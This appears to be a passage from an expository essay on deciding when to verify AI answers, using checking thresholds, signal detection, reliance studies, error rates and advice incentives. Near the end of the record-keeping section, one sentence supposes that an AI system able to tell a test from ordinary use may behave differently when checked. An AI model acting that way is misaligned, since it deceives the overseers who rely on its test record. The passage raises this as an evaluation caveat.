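The same logic applies when the stakes are very high but the answer is easy to do without. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with AI agents acting on stored information, proves that a check has no value if no possible result would change the action. It also finds that at high enough stakes an agent should skip the check and decline to act, if checking is too burdensome compared with what the agent would lose by declining. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a wild mushroom is edible can throw it away without looking it up if they have other food in the house.

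### How a cue changes the estimate

So far p has been the error rate for a whole class of answers. A cue, meaning an observable feature such as hesitation or a citation, can raise or lower it for one particular answer. How far it does so depends on the cue's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the cue appears with wrong answers than with right ones. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the standard formula:

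odds after the cue = likelihood ratio × odds before the cue.

Suppose a colleague is wrong 10% of the time, and speaks fluently when giving 80% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 72 are fluent and right, and 3 are fluent and wrong. A listener who hears a fluent answer can therefore lower the estimated chance of error from 10% to 3 in 75, or 4%. The formula gives the same result, with starting odds of error of 1 to 9 and a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. A halting answer should raise the estimate to 28%, because 7 of the colleague's 25 halting answers are wrong.

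Now suppose that a machine is fluent in 95% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimated chance of error stays at 10% after a fluent answer. A user who applies the ratio they learned from colleagues to the machine will wrongly estimate 4%. If their checking threshold is 5%, they will skip a check they should have made. If a check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors, a 5% threshold implies that an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. Each skipped check therefore saves 4 minutes but loses 8 on average.

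The mistake gets worse if the user counts several related cues separately. Fluency, confidence and good organisation usually occur together in a speaker, so an answer with all three doesn't offer three independent pieces of evidence. Applying the colleague's ratio of 0.375 twice, once for each of two cues, would lower the estimate to about 1.5%, which is justified only if the cues are independent among right answers and among wrong ones.

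### Poor discrimination and a misplaced threshold

People can miss errors because they can't tell which answers are suspicious, or because they can tell but require too much suspicion before they check. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures these separately. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use it to study epistemic vigilance. In the case of checking, the hit rate is the share of wrong answers that a person checks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that they check. Then

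sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. High sensitivity means that the person discriminates well between wrong and right answers. A negative bias means that they check readily, and a positive one that they are reluctant to.

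Imagine three people who each receive 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Wrong answers checked | Right answers checked | Total checks | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 534 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 50 of 100 | 144 of 900 | 194 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 84 of 100 | 144 of 900 | 228 | 2 | 0 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Ana checks more readily. Which of them is better off depends on how much an error matters. If a check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors, Ana's 340 extra checks take 1,360 minutes and catch about 27 more errors, so they are worthwhile if an uncaught error would lose her more than 50 minutes. Telling Ben to be more careful may make him check as readily as Ana, but he would need better cues or more knowledge of the subject to check like Cleo.

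Doctors deciding whether to treat tuberculosis, for example, may set their threshold too high. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies that asked health workers how likely the disease had to be before they would treat it. Their answers were between 20% and 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment gave 2 to 3%. Part of the gap may reflect doctors' values rather than a mistake, because many think it is worse to harm a patient by treating than by failing to treat. In a small Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that participants gave.

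When people make decisions with AI, knowing when to follow it can be a larger problem than how often they follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but in the cases where doing so is most likely to help. The ideal decision-maker may still score below the best possible result because they follow the AI too often or too rarely. The paper calls this shortfall reliance loss. Discrimination loss is the gap between the real person's score and the ideal decision-maker's.

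Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely on AI too much. Participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped. The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard, because Guo and colleagues worked out its choices from the experiment's own results, though they report that a coarser version led to the same conclusions. Participants also had to choose between their own answer and the AI's, with no option to obtain a check.

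General instructions to be careful may mostly shift people's threshold for accepting an answer, rather than help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Basta and colleagues tested this with the roles reversed, by having seven language models decide whether to give in to a user who disagreed with them. Telling the models to change an answer only on evidence they could verify made just one of them better at distinguishing when the user was right from when the user was wrong. Mostly, the instruction changed how readily the models gave in, whether or not the user was right. People may respond differently to such instructions.

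Some people may already be more selective than others about which AI answers they believe. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, had 99 students each rate one AI-written conversation about exercise and mental health. Students who were readier to admit that their views on health might be wrong gave lower credibility ratings to the two pseudoscientific versions (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but not to the accurate one (−0.04). These students seem to have been better at recognizing pseudoscience, rather than more suspicious in general. But with only 33 students per version, the margins of error overlap widely, and the difference between the correlations could be due to chance.

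The distinction also affects what counts as trusting an AI system too much. Researchers commonly define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. By that definition, a person with a threshold of 1.25% who accepts an answer with a 1% chance of error has over-relied if the answer turns out to be wrong. Kubsch instead judges people by how they use the evidence they have. Someone who accepts a claim they have no reason to doubt, given what they know, is calibrated even if the claim is false. Someone who accepts a claim because it sounded confident is not calibrated, even if it is true. Kubsch's standard fits the checking rule better, because following the rule means accepting some errors.

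### Unknown error rates and other people's losses

Users rarely know p, the chance that an answer is wrong, and many can't put a number on L, the loss from acting on an error. Nixon and colleagues suggest working backwards from whatever a person can estimate. If a check has no false alarms, it is worthwhile when L/c is greater than 1/(pd), where c is the time or money the check takes and d is the share of errors it catches. With a 5% error rate and a check that catches 80% of errors, L has to be more than 25 times c. If the check takes two minutes, a user can then ask whether acting on an error would take more than 50 minutes to put right.

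Uncertainty about the error rate, p, doesn't affect a single decision about whether to check an answer. A user who thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should act as if it were 5%. A user who expects to ask many similar questions has a reason to check more at the start, because the early checks also show how often the system is wrong.

Two systems with similar error rates can need different amounts of checking, because one system's errors may be easier to pick out than the other's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

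The rule also doesn't specify whose loss L is. A worker who decides whether to check an AI system's output may bear only part of the harm from an error. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. Ignoring false alarms and the work of redoing a task, the employer would want checking to start at about a sixth of the error rate at which the worker would choose to check. The 14 and 26 units may not include harm to a patient or a customer. A worker can therefore follow the rule and still check less than the employer, patients or customers would want.

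Huang and colleagues also show that small differences in skill can lead to large differences in behaviour. With an error rate of 2%, a loss of 400 per missed error and a check that costs 4, a worker who catches 55% of errors should check every answer, because the error rate is above their threshold of 1.8%. A worker who catches 45% should check none, because their threshold is 2.2%.

This is a problem if checking is also how people keep their skill. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while eroding their ability to do so. As users get worse at spotting errors, d falls and the threshold rises, so under the rule they should check even less. People who want to remain able to judge the work have a reason to check that the formula leaves out. So do students,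 because according to Kubsch much of the learning happens while they check an answer against what they already know.

### When one answer feeds the next

An AI agent may carry out a task in many steps, each using the result of the one before. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error, and an error makes every later result wrong. A user who considers each step separately and checks only when the chance of error is above 2.8% will never check. But after ten steps, the chance that the result is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

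*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* analyses chains of this kind. If a check before each step catches a share ρ of the errors inherited from earlier steps, and each step adds a new error with probability g, then in a long chain the share of wrong results settles at

g / (g + ρ − gρ).

With g at 2%, that is about 2.5% if the check catches 80% of inherited errors and 3.9% if it catches half. With no checks, the chain almost certainly goes wrong in the end. The simple rule fails here because it treats p as fixed, while in a chain p depends on how much the user has already checked. To choose between two checks, the user has to compare the total cost of the whole chain under each. Even a perfect check removes only inherited errors, so it achieves little if most errors are new.

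### Attention to rare errors

People also check less well when they rarely find anything. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed more target items when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when they were common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but in one experiment, when only 10% of the items were targets, it led to more misses, since a majority vote misses any item that most people miss.

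More misses together with fewer false alarms suggest that people raise their threshold. To some extent they should, since a lower p makes a check less worthwhile, but they may do so whatever the stakes and skip checks that a large L would justify. People also detect fewer signals the longer they watch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on this "vigilance decrement", which is worse when signals are rarer.

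*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports lapses of attention among 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and contained an error that the tests didn't detect in the remaining two. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that the tests missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

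When an undetected error came straight after a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to make them relax, even though most of the agent's code in the study was faulty. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall participants did no better after seeing a failure than before, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In earlier interviews for the same project, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

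In the rule, the detection rate d falls along with the error rate p. Suppose that a person catches 80% of errors when 10% of answers are wrong, but only 30% when 2% are wrong. If the loss L is 400, a check at the lower error rate prevents an average loss of 2.4 and costs 4, so it isn't worth making. It would be worth making if the person still caught 80% of errors, because it would then prevent an average loss of 6.4. People deciding whether to check should therefore use the detection rate they will achieve after a long run of correct answers, rather than the rate they achieve when fresh.

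Organisations can pay people to stay vigilant when overseeing an AI system. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed rises steeply as the system improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. For example, if a check takes reviewers 4 units of effort and catches 80% of errors, the bonus for each error caught has to be at least 50 when 10% of answers are wrong and at least 500 when 1% are wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that even well-motivated reviewers can check only a limited amount of work, and that the cost of verifying output can rise as its accuracy improves.

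Occasional checks can be useful even when they rarely find an error. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests that as agents improve, the main value of checking shifts from catching errors to keeping users' trust in line with the agent's accuracy. The Wharton article points out that it also helps if a system's errors are predictable. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are wrong. If the errors could be anywhere, a reviewer has to read 50 answers on average to find one. If they all fall within a recognisable tenth of the questions, the error rate there is 20%, and the reviewer can check only those.

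## Judging competence from a track record

To apply the checking rule, people need an estimate of how often a source is wrong, which they usually form from experience. A client whose accountant has been right about income tax for three years expects the next answer about it to be right too. The client will probably also trust the accountant about pensions, and assume that the accountant is as good now as last year. With an AI system, a good record is weaker evidence of how well the system will do on related topics or next month.

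### Why a few answers reveal so much about a person

People learn related things together, on a course or in a job, so their skills cluster. They also tend to learn the easy parts of a subject first. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, but the reverse is often untrue. Success on a hard question is therefore stronger evidence of competence than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy question is more worrying than failure on a hard one. People also forget slowly enough for an old record to stay useful.

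A reader can test an unfamiliar source on the part of a topic they already know, and trust it on the rest if it passes. The philosopher P.D. Magnus explains in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did.

In 2023, Magnus tested ChatGPT on two related ideas in philosophy of science. The chatbot could explain inductive risk, the idea that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they decide how much evidence is enough. But it often gave terrible answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers discuss under that name. One answer credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C.I. Lewis. Later models may handle this example, but users still can't assume that a model knows two topics equally well just because a person would.

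### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to tracking players' positions in a football match.

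For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to change minds. They also trained a small language model to predict the revisions. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Some of its predictions resemble the way people judge each other. For example, it predicted that seeing an AI system correctly answer a basic question about colour would hardly change what people expect of it on a hard chemistry question, but seeing it fail the basic question would.

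Such expectations can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do arithmetic but no other mathematics. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic always gets right answers. But if the user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

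Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4, the strongest, fitted expectations best (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) under a score for users who rely on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right. It fitted worst (0.379) under a score for users who require 99%. The second score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and is roughly 1 minus the chance of success people gave it on them. People therefore gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly.

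The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes are costly. But all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on this measure, so people gave even the best-fitting model about a 61% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. The study is better evidence that people misjudge language models in general than that they misjudge stronger ones more.

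*Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes human projection, the assumption that what makes a task hard for humans also makes it hard for AI. In its laboratory experiments, ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems did not correlate with how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's success, and their mistaken beliefs persisted after they had seen many results. Making the AI seem less human reduced overuse. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

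### Uneven errors in older and newer models

How hard people find a task is sometimes a fair guide to how well an AI will do it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They measured difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in nearly every case, so people's expectations were roughly right on average.

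The researchers rarely found a level of difficulty low enough that a model's answers could be trusted. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. Except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify, participants accepted too many wrong answers to be safe. These results are dated, since the models are several generations old and the study left out systems that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

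More recent models make fewer errors on many tasks, but their errors are still uneven. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that current models answered nearly all of its multiple-choice questions correctly. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about conditional probabilities or covered topics where scientific knowledge was still changing. A user who knows this can focus their checks on those kinds of questions, as long as real cases resemble the test questions.

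Other failures follow no such pattern. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a task in automating medical assessment. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. A user who tried one of these models once could have seen a perfect result and expected another.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses the problem theoretically. It describes a model's performance as having areas of high competence and areas of high error, and argues that a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if users can't tell which areas are which. None of these three works repeats Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human difficulty, so they don't show how often the newest models fail on questions that people find easy.

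### How people react to an error

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an error on an easy task puts people off more than an error on a hard one. The study showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool got one, three or five of the diagrams wrong, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

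Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants were indifferent to risk, these bids imply that they expected success 54%, 48% and 42% of the time. The tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Participants now had to write the descriptions themselves, and some probably disliked risking money, which could explain why the bids were low. These factors less easily explain why the bids fell so little as errors increased.

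The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on hard ones. Errors on easy diagrams reduced bids by an average of $0.23 and errors on hard ones by $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people sometimes penalise easy errors more when they rate a system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI try to highlight people near railway tracks. Missing somebody who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing somebody easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more. People may notice that an error is strange without letting this affect whether they use the system.

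*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how fast people learn from a system's results. The 240 participants did three tasks with the same simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

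Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose a user thinks a system is right 70% of the time, and gives this belief the weight of ten earlier answers, seven of them right. After one more error, the estimate should fall to 7/11, or about 64%. A user who updates half as much as they should would lower it only to about 67%. Earlier research, which Anthis and colleagues summarise, found that people abandon simple algorithms after even minor mistakes. Both of these 2026 experiments suggest that people can also react too little.

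Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. Participants knew that the same assistant was doing all three tasks, and they had some reason to think that a good system would be good at several things. But they couldn't know how closely its abilities were related, and someone who went from the picture questions to grammar would have expected far too much of it there.

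People's expectations also differed before they had seen any results. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation gave estimates about 8 points higher, on average.

### Choosing between an AI system and a person

People also judge competence when they decide whom to ask. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 Colombian students to imagine 30 situations in which they needed guidance, some factual and some social. For each, the students moved a slider between an AI chatbot and a human adviser. The researchers analysed the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is the speed and direction of that build-up, and the starting point reflects any prior leaning.

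The average drift rate was −1.26 (towards AI) for factual questions and 0.70 (towards people) for social ones. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral. In the model, the students therefore had almost no general leaning towards either adviser, and their preference depended on the kind of question.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that the students were less vigilant towards AI about facts, and that this could help explain why trust in AI collapses after errors. Their experiment didn't test either idea, because the students never saw an answer or an error. Students who quickly chose a chatbot to find a historical date may simply have made a sensible judgement about which source was more likely to get it right.

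*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), by the same researchers, studied whether people turn to AI because they distrust other people. In each of 30 situations, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone, 55 students chose one of five guides. They chose an adult 35.05% of the time, an AI chatbot 28.29%, a peer 25.29%, and otherwise a priest or a voice assistant. In one group of nine situations, they chose the chatbot 73.8% of the time.

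Students who said they trusted priests, peers and adults less tended to choose AI more often. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people leads someone to rely on AI instead. But their statistical model, which also used details such as age and technology use, predicted the choice poorly in the three situations they examined. Given one student who chose AI and one who didn't, it would correctly identify which was which only 54 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

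The design could also produce this pattern without any transfer of trust. A student who must pick one of five guides and rules out three of the others is more likely to pick AI, whatever they think of it. Still, both studies suggest that people consider the topic when they choose an informant, as epistemic vigilance theory predicts. But knowing that AI is better for facts than for personal matters doesn't help people tell which of its factual answers are wrong.

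### Changes of version and wording

People rarely gain or lose much competence overnight, but a chatbot can change between one conversation and the next, because its developer can retrain or adjust the model without changing the name or the website. Magnus adds that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the developer may have corrected only that answer. Checking whether a new version still makes a few well-known mistakes is therefore a poor way to test it.

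Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model could fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed with "3913 + 92 =". They tested each task with 15 natural wordings and found that the models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording than the others, though still sensitive in some cases. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* states that small changes in phrasing, formatting or the length of the surrounding text can still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

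Earlier parts of a conversation can have the same effect. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, it said it had no information. After questions about inductive risk, it wrote several paragraphs on the thesis. A colleague's good experience with a system may therefore not carry over to a user who phrases questions differently or asks them in the middle of a long conversation.

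### When agreement is weak evidence

A user who doubts an answer may ask again or ask a different chatbot. If two sources make mistakes independently, their agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and their errors are independent. They will both be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about 1. Even if they give the same wrong answer to that question, only about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

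Now suppose that the two models give the same wrong answer on 6 of the 10 questions each gets wrong. They agree on 92 questions and are wrong on 6 of those, so agreement lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 6.5%. Disagreement is more useful, because each model is wrong on 4 of the 8 questions where they disagree. A user who sees them disagree should therefore raise the estimated chance that the first model is wrong from 10% to 50%.

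In the medical genetics test, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The study suggests that overlapping training data or shared learned associations may be responsible, though it couldn't establish the cause. Agreement between models may therefore be least informative on hard questions, where users most want a second opinion, although this evidence comes from one narrow subject. Magnus similarly argues that consulting several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than consulting one once.

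Asking the same model again can't reveal a mistake it makes every time, but it does help with errors that vary from run to run. *Beyond accuracy* cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which, in 83% of cases, a ranking based on one run reversed the order of at least one pair of models compared with the majority over three runs.

Users of the same model also tend to get the same mistakes. If five people in an office got a figure from the same chatbot, their agreement is little more evidence than one answer would be. A mistaken accountant misleads only their own clients, who can compare the advice they got with what other accountants told their clients. But when one user of a chatbot finds an error, everyone who asks it similar questions can learn from that error.

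### Keeping a record

Magnus argues that giving chatbots a single error rate makes no sense, because the rate depends on the system, the date, the topic and the wording. A user can answer much of this objection by estimating a narrower rate, for one version of one system on one kind of task, with questions worded in the usual way.

1. Keep a separate record for each kind of task and each version of the system. If the provider doesn't show the version, write down the date.
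2. Choose which answers to check at random before reading them, for example by rolling a die for each answer and checking it on a six.
3. Check the chosen answers against something other than another chatbot, and record whether they were right.
4. Start a new record when the version or the kind of task changes.

Random choice matters because people otherwise tend to check answers that look suspicious, which may be wrong more often than the rest, or answers that are easy to check, which may be wrong less often. Users should still check an answer that worries them, but count it towards the error rate only if the die had already selected it.

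A run of correct answers puts a limit on how high the error rate is likely to be. If a system is wrong with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 60 checked answers without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. After 300, the limit is about 1%. The approximation is a little too high for short runs, so the table gives exact limits. It also gives the limits if one of the checked answers was wrong.

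| Answers checked | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A system that gets a quarter of its answers wrong could still give ten correct answers in a row, so such a run is weaker evidence than it may seem. A user would need about 240 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the 1.25% checking threshold for the tax question. For the shop question, where the threshold is 50%, five would be enough.

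This standard is cautious because the checking rule uses an average estimate of the error rate rather than an upper limit. If a user starts out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, their average estimate after n correct answers is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 1.25% after 79. Most people won't check even that many answers to one kind of question.

Dividing the record into narrow categories leaves less evidence about each one. If a user checks 60 answers, spread equally across six kinds of task, and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 26% for each kind, compared with 4.9% for all 60 together. It is therefore best to separate tasks only when there is some reason to expect their error rates to differ. Colleagues who use the same version for the same work can also combine their records to get a useful limit much sooner.

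The limit also depends on the quality of the checks. If they catch only 80% of errors, 60 answers that pass put the error rate below about 3/(0.8 × 60), or 6.25%, rather than 5%. It can be wrong for other reasons too:

- The system has changed since the checks, or the user now asks a different kind of question.
- The errors come in groups. If 60 answers come from six conversations, and each conversation is either all right or all wrong, the user has really made six checks, which puts the limit at 39%.
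- The user asked one question many times. Sixty correct answers to the same question show only that the system can reliably answer that question.
- The user started counting again after every error. Someone who keeps going long enough will eventually see 60 correct answers in a row even from a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

The limit applies to how often errors occur, not how much harm they do. A system that is wrong once in 500 answers will probably pass 300 checks, even if that one error is a dangerous dose of a medicine. The calculation also assumes that the source performs equally well whether or not anyone will check its work. If a person or an AI system can tell a test from ordinary use, a perfect record may show only how they behave when tested.

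## Judging motives and what keeps a source honest

People judge an informant's benevolence as well as their competence, because a source with a good track record may know the right answer and still have a reason to give a different one. A salesman can know which washing machine breaks down and recommend it anyway because it pays the highest commission.

### How people discount advice from someone who gains by it

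In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of players answer the same questions online, one after the other. When the players competed, the first gave less honest advice and the second relied on it less. People may be slightly wary of advice in general. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that players in this task moved 34% of the way towards a number the other player offered as advice, and 37% of the way towards an answer they had secretly seen.

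Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how much a listener ought to discount advice from an interested speaker. In their model, the speaker considers how an action would turn out for both people:

joint value = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × speaker's benefit.

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone who considers only themselves to 1 for someone who considers only the listener. The speaker is more likely to recommend an action if its joint value is higher. The listener judges the recommendation by comparing how likely this speaker would be to make it if it were good advice and if it were bad.

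Suppose a speaker can recommend a credit card that has an even chance of suiting the listener better than the alternative. The better card is worth 1 unit to the listener and the worse one nothing, and the speaker may get a referral bonus worth 1 unit. The joint value of an outcome is λ times the listener's payoff plus 1 − λ times the speaker's, where λ is 0.25 for a stranger and 0.75 for a romantic partner. D is the joint value if the listener takes this card minus the joint value if they take the other. In a simple version of the model, the chance that the speaker recommends the card is 1/(1 + e^(−4D)), where the 4 reflects how consistently speakers choose what they value more. For a stranger with a bonus, D is 1 if the card is better for the listener and 0.5 if it is worse, so the stranger will probably recommend it either way.

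| Speaker | Recommends the card if it is better | Recommends it if it is worse | Chance that it is better, given the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, no bonus | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Stranger, bonus | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Partner, no bonus | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Partner, bonus | 98% | 12% | 89% |

The bonus makes the stranger's advice almost worthless but hardly affects the partner's. It gives the listener another explanation for the advice, so the advice is weaker evidence about the card, even though the card itself is no worse. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

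Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 626 Americans, who judged recommendations about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the adviser's bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants believed the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. Their average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence, explained individual answers about equally well.

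A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations. This time the speaker and listener gained together, for instance by splitting the referral bonus equally. Larger bonuses made people think better of the recommended card, the opposite of what the simple rule predicted. Oktar and colleagues conclude that incentives increase trust when both sides share the pay-off. But a bonus for the listener makes a card better whoever recommends it, so participants may have been valuing the bonus rather than trusting the adviser. The experiment gives clearer evidence that people consider what an incentive is tied to and don't discount all paid advice alike.

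In both experiments, the researchers told participants about the incentive. In the second, they also explained how the pay-offs were linked and excluded 83 people who still misunderstood. The results show that people can make good use of a motive they know about, but not that they can detect a hidden one.

### When a weak argument counts against the speaker

A speaker with something to gain can mislead without saying anything false. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A listener who knows about the funding can ask what the researcher would have said if the results had been better.

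Suppose half the used cars on sale are sound, and 80% of the sound cars and 20% of the faulty ones have a full service history. Whether or not they have that history, 60% of sound cars and 50% of faulty ones have new tyres. If a mechanic with nothing to sell happens to mention that a car has new tyres, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 60/110, or about 55%.

A seller would have mentioned a full service history if the car had one, so a buyer who hears only about the new tyres can infer that it doesn't. Of 100 sound cars, 20 have no full history, and 12 of those have new tyres. Of 100 faulty cars, 80 have no full history, and 40 of those have new tyres. The chance that the car is sound is therefore 12 in 52, or 23%. A true remark that the tyres are new is weak evidence for the car when it comes from the mechanic, but fairly strong evidence against it when it comes from the seller.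 Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested whether the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker. The 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all five revealed one of them. The contestant would win if the participant judged the sticks long or, in other rounds, short. Beforehand, participants had said which stick they would expect such a contestant to show.

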